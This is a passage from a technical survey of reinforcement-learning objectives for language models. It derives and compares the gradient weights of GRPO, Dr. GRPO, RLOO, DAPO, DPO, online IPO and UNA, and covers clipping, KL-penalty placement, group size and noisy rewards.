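Bay and Yearick derive the exact size of this effect. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, with $k$ between 1 and $G-1$, and let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong responses. The group's standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO gives each correct response the weight $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaging over the group gives

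$$g_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The same calculation gives $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ for Dr. GRPO and $\frac{G}{G-1}\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ for RLOO. All three methods move the policy away from the wrong responses and towards the correct ones, and differ only in the coefficient of $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$. DAPO keeps GRPO's coefficient and replaces the groups in which it is zero.

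The identity is exact for right-or-wrong rewards on the first update after sampling, ignoring length normalisation and the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick also call $\sigma$ the size of the update, which is true in their one-parameter example because the difference $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ always has length 1. In a real network, that difference varies in length from prompt to prompt, so two groups with equal $\sigma$ can produce updates of very different sizes.

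The identity also shows that GRPO gives evenly split prompts more weight overall than almost decided ones, contrary to a common description of its difficulty bias. With eight responses, the factor for the whole prompt is 0.50 in a 4–4 group and 0.33 in a 7–1 group. Under Dr. GRPO the factors are 0.25 and 0.11, which favours the evenly split prompt even more strongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes GRPO as emphasising almost decided prompts over evenly split ones. This is true of the largest individual weights, since the odd one out in a 7–1 group has a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 in a 4–4 group.

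As groups grow, Dr. GRPO's average update approaches the gradient of the success rate $p$, and GRPO's approaches the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising a success rate from 0 to 10% adds over three times as much to GRPO's objective as raising it from 45% to 55%, but the two gains count equally for Dr. GRPO. On the Big-Math success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 24.7% of the total gradient with GRPO and 13.9% with Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the shares are much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because such prompts often produce groups with no signal.

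They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, the average success rate reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from GRPO's larger steps, since $\sigma$ is always at least twice $\sigma^2$. The simulation left out any influence of one prompt on another, so it cannot show whether the extra weight on hard prompts helps a language model.

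Giving rare correct answers extra weight is useful only if they result from good reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that a single correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 3.87, regardless of how it was reached. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a lucky guess gets the same weight as an equally rare correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

### Importance ratios and clipping

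Sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from each round of responses. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 256 prompts per round and 16 per update, giving 16 updates per round. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being updated.

PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's weight by its importance ratio $\rho_t$, the current policy's probability of the token divided by that of the policy that sampled it. They then limit the correction by clipping. With advantage $A$ and clipping range $\epsilon$, training maximises

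$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

When the clipped term is smaller, it is constant, so the token's gradient weight is zero. Otherwise the weight is $\rho_t A$. The table shows the resulting weights for $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Advantage | $\rho_t = 0.7$ | $\rho_t = 1$ | $\rho_t = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.3 |

Clipping stops the update only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction of the advantage. For example, when a token has become 30% more likely, training stops raising its probability if the response is good, but still lowers it, with a stronger update, if the response is bad.

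As in the simplified PPO weight derived earlier, every ratio is 1 on the first update of a round, so clipping has no effect on that update. If a developer makes only one update per round, two methods that differ only in clipping range are therefore the same method. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* points out that clipping limits only the ratio, not the advantage. The weight of 3.87 therefore enters the first update in full.

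DAPO sets separate limits on the relative change in a token's probability in each round, 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases. The higher upper limit matters mostly for unlikely tokens. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its updates stop, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. A limit of 0.28 lets the unlikely token reach 1.28%.

Correcting each token separately is only approximate, because the exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. That product is very unstable. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 145. GSPO, another group-based method, uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This average stays close to 1, so the clipping range must be much narrower. Yang and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. For a 500-token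 response, the upper limit still allows the probability of the whole response to rise by about 22%.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the update that subtracts the group's average reward without assuming that the responses come from any particular policy. It recommends regularising the updates when the data are off-policy. On this view, clipping may help mainly by limiting how far the policy moves rather than by making the importance correction more accurate.

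### Length normalisation

GRPO averages the token losses within each response, then over the group. DAPO sums the token losses across the group and divides by the total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides that sum by a constant that does not depend on response length.

Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 400, with advantages of +1 and −1. As with SimPO, each token of the shorter answer gets four times the weight. A longer wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, and a shorter correct answer gets a stronger push per token. The guide *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO's change when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

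With DAPO and Dr. GRPO, every token in this group has a weight of the same size. The 400-token answer has four times as much total weight as the 100-token one, as the gradient of the average reward requires. The two methods differ in how they weight one group relative to another. If every response to a prompt doubles in length, DAPO halves the weight of each token and Dr. GRPO leaves it unchanged.

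GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. As in SimPO, this also makes an opening that all the responses share more likely when the correct answers are shorter. Without the division, the advantages on the shared opening cancel.

### Where to put the KL penalty

RLHF with PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, which gives the weight derived earlier, $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, which gives a different gradient.

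*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples. K1 is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. K3 is $u - 1 - \log u$, where $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a token, and it is usually less noisy. Both estimates are unbiased, but their gradients may not be unbiased estimates of the divergence's gradient.

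| Estimate and placement | Gradient of the intended penalty? | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | No | Stable |

K1 fails as a loss term because its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The penalty adds noise but does not hold the policy near the reference model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) confirmed this with an 8B Llama 3 model. With K1 in the loss, the policy drifted furthest from the reference model for a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$.

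With K3 in the loss, GRPO's gradient adds $\beta(u-1)$ to each token's weight. If a token becomes 100 times as likely as under the reference model, this term is −0.99$\beta$, and it can never go below −$\beta$. If a token becomes 100 times less likely, the term is +99$\beta$. Using the log-ratio in the reward instead would give −4.6$\beta$ and +4.6$\beta$ in these cases. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from concentrating on a few favoured tokens, but strongly discourages the policy from abandoning tokens that the reference model uses.

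Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics with RLOO. With $\beta = 0.05$, putting K1 in the reward beat GRPO's version by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. They recommend it as the default. However, smaller values of $\beta$ gave better results with both versions, so K1 may have done better partly because it restrains the policy less at the same $\beta$. The Llama 3 experiments in *On a few pitfalls* showed little difference among the other estimates while the policy stayed close to the reference model.

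GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a small penalty in the reward. If all four answers in a group are correct and have penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, their rewards differ only by these penalties, and GRPO gives them weights of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These tiny differences then have as much influence as a difference between right and wrong answers. RLOO and Dr. GRPO keep the penalty's influence small because they do not divide by the standard deviation.

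A separate KL term avoids this problem, but it can't indicate which response is better when all of them score the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that when every response in a group is equally unsafe, only the KL term affects the update, and it just pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

### Bias in group-based advantages

Yang and colleagues show that group-based advantages are biased among groups with mixed rewards. On hard prompts, these groups contain more correct answers than usual, so their average reward overstates the policy's success rate. If the success rate is $p = 0.1$ and each group has eight responses, the average reward in mixed groups is 0.176. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore seem to get too little weight, and wrong answers to easy prompts too small a penalty.

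The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that the average update favours easy prompts. As with the similar claim about dynamic sampling, the apparent bias comes from leaving out groups whose rewards are all equal, and Yang and colleagues state that it disappears when all groups are included. In this example, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the ideal 0.90 because the average is scaled by $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8. This factor is the same for every prompt, and RLOO removes it.

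Their remedy, HA-DW, compares each prompt's success rate with a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. It increases the weight of correct answers to harder prompts and wrong answers to easier ones, and reduces the other weights. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 46.5% to 48.7% with groups of eight responses. Doubling the group size without HA-DW gave only 47.0%. The gain persisted over five runs, but it shrank to 0.6 points when the checker's correctness labels on some hard prompts were deliberately reversed.

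These results show that the new weights can help, but not that they help by removing a bias. HA-DW also multiplies every weight by a constant, whose effect the optimiser should largely cancel. Yet changing that constant from 1.0 to 1.3 accounted for 1.3 of the 2.2 points gained, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

Larger groups do make the estimates better. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's bias from finite groups shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, once its overall scale is set aside. Zhou and colleagues show that the RLOO update is an average over all pairs of responses in the group:

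$$\hat{g} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

This average is unbiased for any group of two or more. As the group grows, its error approaches that of an ideal method that uses the prompt's true value. In *BiasGRPO* (2026), which used a reward model to reduce social bias, results improved on every benchmark as groups grew from two to four to eight, though only slightly on one.

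With a fixed number of responses per update, however, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, write the mean squared error of the update for $B$ prompts as

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the ideal update varies between prompts, $c_2$ measures the noise that would remain even with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating the baseline. For a fixed total $BG$, the error is smallest when $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. For example, if $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, the best group size is 8.

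Zhou and colleagues argued that the best group size depends only on the data and the model, so developers would not need to retune it for a longer run. Gong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that the best size could also change during training. Re-estimating it about every 50 updates worked better than fixed group sizes on mathematics and code.

### When the rewards are noisy scores

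Most of these results assume a checker that marks answers right or wrong. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so Yang and colleagues' concern about mixed groups mostly doesn't apply. The greater risk with a reward model is that the differences between its scores are meaningless.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which removes information about how far apart they are. Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 give weights of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9. The second group may contain four equally good responses whose scores differ only by noise, but it changes the policy as strongly as the first. *RAGEN-2* proves that the variance of the noise in such an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO and RLOO don't divide by the standard deviation, so they would give the second group a twentieth of the weight of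 the first.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a reward model trained on comparisons. Removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made the responses more varied. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were reliable right-or-wrong scores.

Random errors in right-or-wrong rewards are easier to handle. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. If the true success rate is $p$, the observed rate is $0.1 + 0.7p$, so its gradient is 0.7 times the true one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that such errors shrink Dr. GRPO's average update by this factor without changing its direction, whereas in GRPO they also distort the standard deviation used to scale the update. Correcting for the estimated error rates raised accuracy in mathematics by up to 6.7 points.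 The correction assumes random errors. It would not help with a judge that consistently favors longer answers, because that bias changes the direction of the update.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cause harm even when the scores contain no errors. Suppose a model forecasts an event that has an 80% chance of happening, and one group contains forecasts of 80% and 95%. The reward is the negative squared error (the Brier score), which on average is higher for the 80% forecast. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores 0.04 higher than the 80% forecast. If it does not, the 95% forecast scores 0.26 lower. Without division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain. GRPO gives the higher-scoring forecast a weight of +1 and the other −1 in both cases, so the 95% forecast has an average weight of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training makes the model overconfident.

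*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this effect in general, and *AlphaBet* (2026) found it in a language model trained to forecast events. Dividing by the standard deviation made the model's predicted probabilities steadily worse but hardly affected how often its top choice was right, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Removing the division can hurt training, however. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Without the division, a model produced the right format 0% of the time, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. Normalising each reward separately before adding them raised the figure to 81% and gave the best accuracy. When a single reward model supplies the scores, a developer can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which sets the overall scale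 of the weights without changing the balance between prompts.

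## Checking whether two methods make the same update

Losses that look unrelated can train a model in the same way, and two papers can use one name for different training. Comparing the updates settles most such cases. It takes four steps:

1. Check that both methods draw prompts and responses in the same way, including any filtering and the rule that forms pairs.
2. Write out the weight of every response in one convention, with any factor of $1/|y|$ included, and compare the signs and ratios.
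3. If the ratio between the two sets of weights is constant, ask whether the learning rate or the optimiser removes it.
4. Find out whether the match holds for one step, throughout training, or only at the optimum.

Two methods with different weights can still make the same average update if the responses come from the current policy. For example, subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from online RFT's weights of 1 and 0 gives weights of +0.5 and −0.5, but the average update stays the same. On a fixed dataset the two sets of weights give different updates, because the average log-probability gradient of stored responses is generally not zero.

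Changing the learning rate can compensate for a difference between two methods' gradient weights only if the ratio of those weights is the same for all responses, prompts and training steps. This ratio is constant for RLOO and Dr. GRPO, but for GRPO and Dr. GRPO it varies from prompt to prompt.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice, cancel a constant factor in the loss. But if the factor applies to only one of two losses in the same run, it changes the balance between them. Yan and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined DPO with GRPO. A constant factor can also matter when a run caps the overall length of the gradient, as many do. With a cap of 1, gradients of length 0.2 and 0.8 pass unchanged, but if both are multiplied by ten, both are cut to length 1.

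### GRPO with two responses

In a group of two with unequal rewards, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of +1 and −1. Leaving aside length normalisation, GRPO's update for the group is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

DPO's update for the same pair is the same bracketed term multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. When the margin $m$ is zero, this coefficient is $\beta/2$, so the two updates differ only by the constant factor $\beta$. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) conclude that GRPO is "secretly" DPO.

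In a larger group, the update is proportional to the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, by the standard-deviation identity. This difference equals the average of the bracket over every pair of a correct and a wrong response. With one correct response in a group of four, for example, the update is 0.43 times the average over three pairs. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove a version of this for agents that use tools over several turns, assuming right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a pairwise form that keeps the clipping.

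Because GRPO normalises by length, its update on a pair of responses has the same direction as SimPO's, and it matches DPO's direction only when the two responses are equally long.

The weights also change differently over several updates on the same pair. Clipping abruptly sets GRPO's weight on a token in the preferred response to zero, whereas DPO's weight shrinks smoothly.

The source of the responses matters even more, because the same weights can work on fresh responses and fail on old ones. GRPO's weights of +1 and −1 don't shrink as the policy improves, but mixed pairs, which have one correct and one incorrect response, become rarer. At a success rate of 99%, they make up only 2% of pairs. In a fixed dataset they don't become rarer, and the same constant weights made Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerate.

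Truong and colleagues use the shared direction to argue that DPO can replace GRPO and use less compute. Their method samples several attempts from the current policy and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. The score is correctness minus small penalties for tool calls and reasoning steps. If every attempt is correct, GRPO with correctness as its only reward makes no update. Their rule still forms a pair, based only on the penalties, and a DPO loss gives that pair as much weight as a pair of a right and a wrong answer when the margin is zero. The pairing rule therefore changes what the policy learns, even though DPO and GRPO share the same direction for any given pair.

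### What the experiment with groups of two tested

Wu, Ma and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of either 2 or 16 responses to each problem. Both setups made ten passes over about 7,500 problems, so groups of 2 needed 150,000 responses instead of 1.2 million, and training took about a fifth of the time. Across the five combinations of model and training set, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 22.4% before training to 38.3% with groups of 2 and 39.4% with groups of 16. Groups of 2 thus achieved about 94% of the gain from groups of 16. The paper's figure of 98.1% compares final performance, which includes what the models could do before training.

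This is a useful saving, but none of the runs used DPO, so the experiment can't show that DPO would have done as well. The runs differed in more than group size. Each batch held 512 responses, so the small-group runs covered eight times as many prompts per update. They also made an eighth as many updates and used eight times the learning rate.

Group size also changes the average update. For a group of two, the average update is exactly $\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the success rate. For very large groups, this is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives very hard and very easy prompts extra weight in GRPO. Changing the learning rate can't compensate for this factor. Wu, Ma and colleagues derive the factor and call it a design choice, although elsewhere they describe group size as affecting only the sampling. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the factor,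 groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 had similar training curves.

In other experiments, larger groups worked better under some conditions. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, the training objective fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7B models. The models learned the most from a given number of problems with groups of 32, but small groups were better when computation was scarce.

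### The first step of DPO on fresh pairs

DPO also has a close relation to reinforcement learning that does not involve groups. Suppose the current policy writes two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently, and a judge prefers $y$ with probability $p(y \succ y')$. Write $s(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $m$ for the implicit reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$. Averaging DPO's update over the two possible labels gives

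$$\beta\big[p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m)\big]\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = \beta\big[p(y \succ y') - \sigma(m)\big]\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)$$

At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so $m = 0$ and $\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{2}$. The average over pairs is then

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(s(y) - s(y'))\big] = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\,s(y)\big] = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\,s(y)\big]$$

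The first equality holds because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both factors, so $s(y)$ and $-s(y')$ contribute equally. The second holds because $s(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. By the REINFORCE rule, the result is $2\beta$ times the gradient of

$$W(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y' \sim \bar{\pi}}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. DPO's first step thus raises the policy's win rate against itself as it stands. The copy has to be frozen, because a policy's win rate against a moving copy of itself is always 50% and has no gradient. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, derive DPO's gradient for any sampling distribution, and their formula gives this result as a special case.

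Winning more often differs slightly from earning more reward. The table uses the earlier question about Australia's capital, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The last two columns give the first-step weights with a baseline subtracted, and the DPO column omits the factor $2\beta$.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Win rate against the policy | DPO weight | RLHF weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
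| "Sydney" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.8 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 2 | 0.74 | +0.24 | +1.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |

The two sets of weights are nearly proportional here because the logistic function is almost linear for small reward differences. If the rewards were ten times as large, RLHF would still give "Canberra" six times the weight of "I don't know". In DPO, that ratio would fall from about 5 to 3.5, since a win rate can't exceed 100%.

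The derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent draws. Many developers instead sample $N$ responses and pair the best with the worst. If a response scores higher than a share $F$ of what the policy writes, its average first-step weight is then

$$\frac{\beta N}{2}\big[F^{N-1} - (1-F)^{N-1}\big]$$

With $N = 2$, this is the win-rate weight, and a response at the top gets twice the weight of one at the 75th percentile. With $N = 8$, it gets 7.5 times the weight. Best-against-worst pairing therefore concentrates the update on the extremes, even though the loss is the same.

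### Online IPO and self-play

DPO's match with the win rate ends once the margins move away from zero. For IPO, a version of it lasts throughout training. Online IPO samples both responses from the current policy at every step and applies IPO's squared loss. Averaging over the two labels, as before, gives each pair the coefficient

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\big[p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau\rho\big]$$

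where $\rho$ is now the log-ratio of $y$ minus that of $y'$. Because $\rho$ enters linearly, it splits into one term for each response. The average update therefore gives each response the weight

$$\frac{4}{\tau}\left[p(y \succ \pi_\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p(y \succ \pi_\theta)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from the policy. Apart from the factor in front, this is the update for self-play, in which the policy tries to beat a frozen copy of itself under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Calandriello and colleagues prove the equivalence and give the factor as $2/\tau$, because their calculation counts only one of the two labels for each pair. A learning rate absorbs either factor as long as $\tau$ stays fixed.

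In DPO, $\sigma(m)$ doesn't split in this way, so online DPO and self-play diverge after the first step and generally end at different policies. For example, if a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and people prefer one of them 80% of the time, then with $\beta = \tau = 1$ online DPO ends up giving that response a probability of 80%, and online IPO 57%. Setting $\tau$ to 0.216 would make the two methods match on this prompt. But on a similar prompt where people prefer one response 95% of the time, DPO would then end at 95% and IPO at 89%, so no single setting makes them match on every prompt.

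Two methods can make different updates during training and still end at the same policy. Nash-MD samples only the opponent's response from the mixture of the policy and the reference model, while IPO-MD, proposed by Calandriello and colleagues, samples both responses from it. The two methods put the same weight on any given response, apart from a constant, but their updates differ because they average over differently sampled responses. Both stop at the same policy because all responses have equal weight there.

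Two methods can make the same average update but differ in how noisy their estimates of it are. Online IPO changes the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas the usual self-play estimate changes only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both responses makes the estimate no noisier, but whether that condition holds depends on the policy and the preferences.

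They also compared the methods on summarisation, with 770-million-parameter policies, three runs per method and a PaLM 2 model as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons and Nash-MD in 62%, and it was level with IPO-MD. The result against online DPO shows that the two methods differ in practice. The comparison didn't include plain self-play, so it doesn't test the equivalence.

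A different sampling rule can make online DPO approximately follow the RLHF objective beyond the first step. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses one such sampler, called PILAF. Near the optimum, DPO's coefficient $p - \sigma(m)$ is roughly the remaining error in the reward difference multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at $m$. PILAF draws each pair with a probability inversely proportional to that slope, which cancels the slope and leaves a coefficient that is linear in that error, like IPO's. To get these probabilities, it sometimes draws one response from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model and the other from a version moved closer to it.

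The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the policy fits them poorly. It also leaves a factor that varies by prompt, so prompts with large margins get smaller steps than they would in RLHF.

### The shared optimum of RLHF and DPO

The best-known equivalence, between DPO and RLHF, concerns only the end of training. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$, the average DPO coefficient for a pair is $\beta[\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(m)]$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards and $m$ is the implicit reward margin. At the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$, $m = \Delta r$ for every pair, so every coefficient is zero. The average update is therefore zero regardless of which pairs the dataset contains or how often they appear. Before that point, the pairs' gradients point in different directions, and their frequencies determine the path the policy takes.

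For DPO to reach $\pi^*$, the data must also cover every response, and the policy must be able to represent $\pi^*$. RLHF needs a reward model that can represent $r$. Both methods need unlimited data and complete optimisation. Each of these conditions can fail.

If the preference pairs never include some possible response, DPO has infinitely many optima. Suppose the data on Australia's capital compare only "Sydney" and "I don't know". With the rewards above and $\beta = 1$, any policy that makes "I don't know" 1.09 times as likely as "Sydney" minimises the loss, whether it answers "Canberra" 1% or 99% of the time. Calandriello and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can even give the responses in the dataset an arbitrarily small total probability. RLHF's KL penalty removes some of this freedom, but its reward model still has to extrapolate a score for "Canberra".

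**Cyclic preferences.** When preferences form a cycle, no reward fits them exactly, so no policy makes every pair's coefficient zero, and the optimum depends on the sampling. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a unique optimum if every response can appear in the data, though there is generally no closed formula for it. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With a uniform reference model, $\beta = 1$ and uniform sampling, DPO gives each response a probability of one third. If 80% of the sampled responses are B and 10% each are A and C, it gives A about 64%, B 25% and C 10%. A's share rises because most comparisons now involve B, which A usually beats.

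*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies policies that can't represent $\pi^*$. In that case, DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express. The measure of closeness depends on how many times each pair of responses was compared.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The response probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability relative to the third's lowers the second's. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. The table gives the optimal policies for $\beta = 1$.

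| Training | First response (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, only pairs of first and third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 20% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

When all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that the first is better. But in this policy, raising the probability of the first response lowers the probability of the second, which is the best, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The labels contain no errors beyond the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, and more comparisons of the same two responses wouldn't help. RLHF, given an accurate reward model, accounts for the second response because the policy samples it.

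The example shows that reversals are possible, but a language model has far more freedom than the example allows, so it doesn't show that they are common. Gopalan and colleagues also base their general analysis on large values of $\beta$, which keep the policy close to the reference model. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to make up for rewards that the policy can't represent, and it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

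**A restricted reward model.** The reward model can also be the weaker component. Shi, Song and colleagues compare the methods with unlimited data and score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

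In the bottom right cell, RLHF and DPO perform equally if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, and online DPO can outperform both. In the bottom left cell, online DPO doesn't always close the gap, even with PILAF. The choice between RLHF and DPO therefore depends partly on which model limits performance. A developer has some reason to prefer DPO when pairing a small reward model with a much larger policy, and RLHF when pairing a small policy with a capable reward model.

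RLHF may need fewer comparisons than DPO even when the policy and reward model can both express everything they need. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error is at least proportional to $d/n$ for DPO, but about $k \log d / n$ for a reward model trained to use few features. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, these differ by a factor of about 29, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the reward's sparsity here because its implicit reward depends on the policy's parameters, which are not sparse. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' explanation of the online advantage, although ordinary reward models aren't explicitly trained to be sparse.

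### UNA and the missing normaliser

*UNA* (Wang, Bi et al., 2024) claims to unify RLHF, DPO and KTO in one supervised method. UNA computes a response's implicit reward, $h = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and trains the policy to match it to an explicit reward from people, a reward model or an AI judge. For preference pairs, UNA is the same as DPO, and the paper reports identical benchmark scores for the two.

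The claim needs more care for individual scores, because UNA leaves out the last term of the reward formula behind DPO, $r = h + \beta \log Z(x)$. The paper's proof arrives at the full formula with an unspecified constant $\lambda$ in place of $Z(x)$, then sets $\lambda = 1$. But $\lambda$ has to equal $Z(x)$, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. Wang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is the special case $Z(x) = 1$. The survey by Wang and colleagues nevertheless describes UNA as eliminating the normaliser.

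Scores of 0 and 1 show why the special case rarely applies. For the implicit rewards to match these scores exactly, the policy would have to give every response with a score of 0 the same probability as the reference model does, and every response with a score of 1 a higher probability, so the probabilities would sum to more than one. If the reference model is right 30% of the time on a prompt and $\beta = 0.1$, $Z(x)$ is about 6,600, and the implicit rewards at the RLHF optimum are 0.12 for right answers and −0.88 for wrong ones. On a prompt where it is right 1% of the time, they are 0.46 and −0.54. Because the difference between score and implicit reward varies by prompt, subtracting one constant from all the scores can't fix the problem.

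Whether this matters depends on where the responses come from. With a squared error, the chain rule gives each response the weight

$$w(x,y) = 2\beta\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is $2\beta$ times the RLHF weight. If the current policy generates the responses, online UNA therefore makes the same average update as RLHF at every step. The missing $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it acts as a baseline. Leaving it out adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. Training still stops at the RLHF optimum, even though the scores never match exactly.

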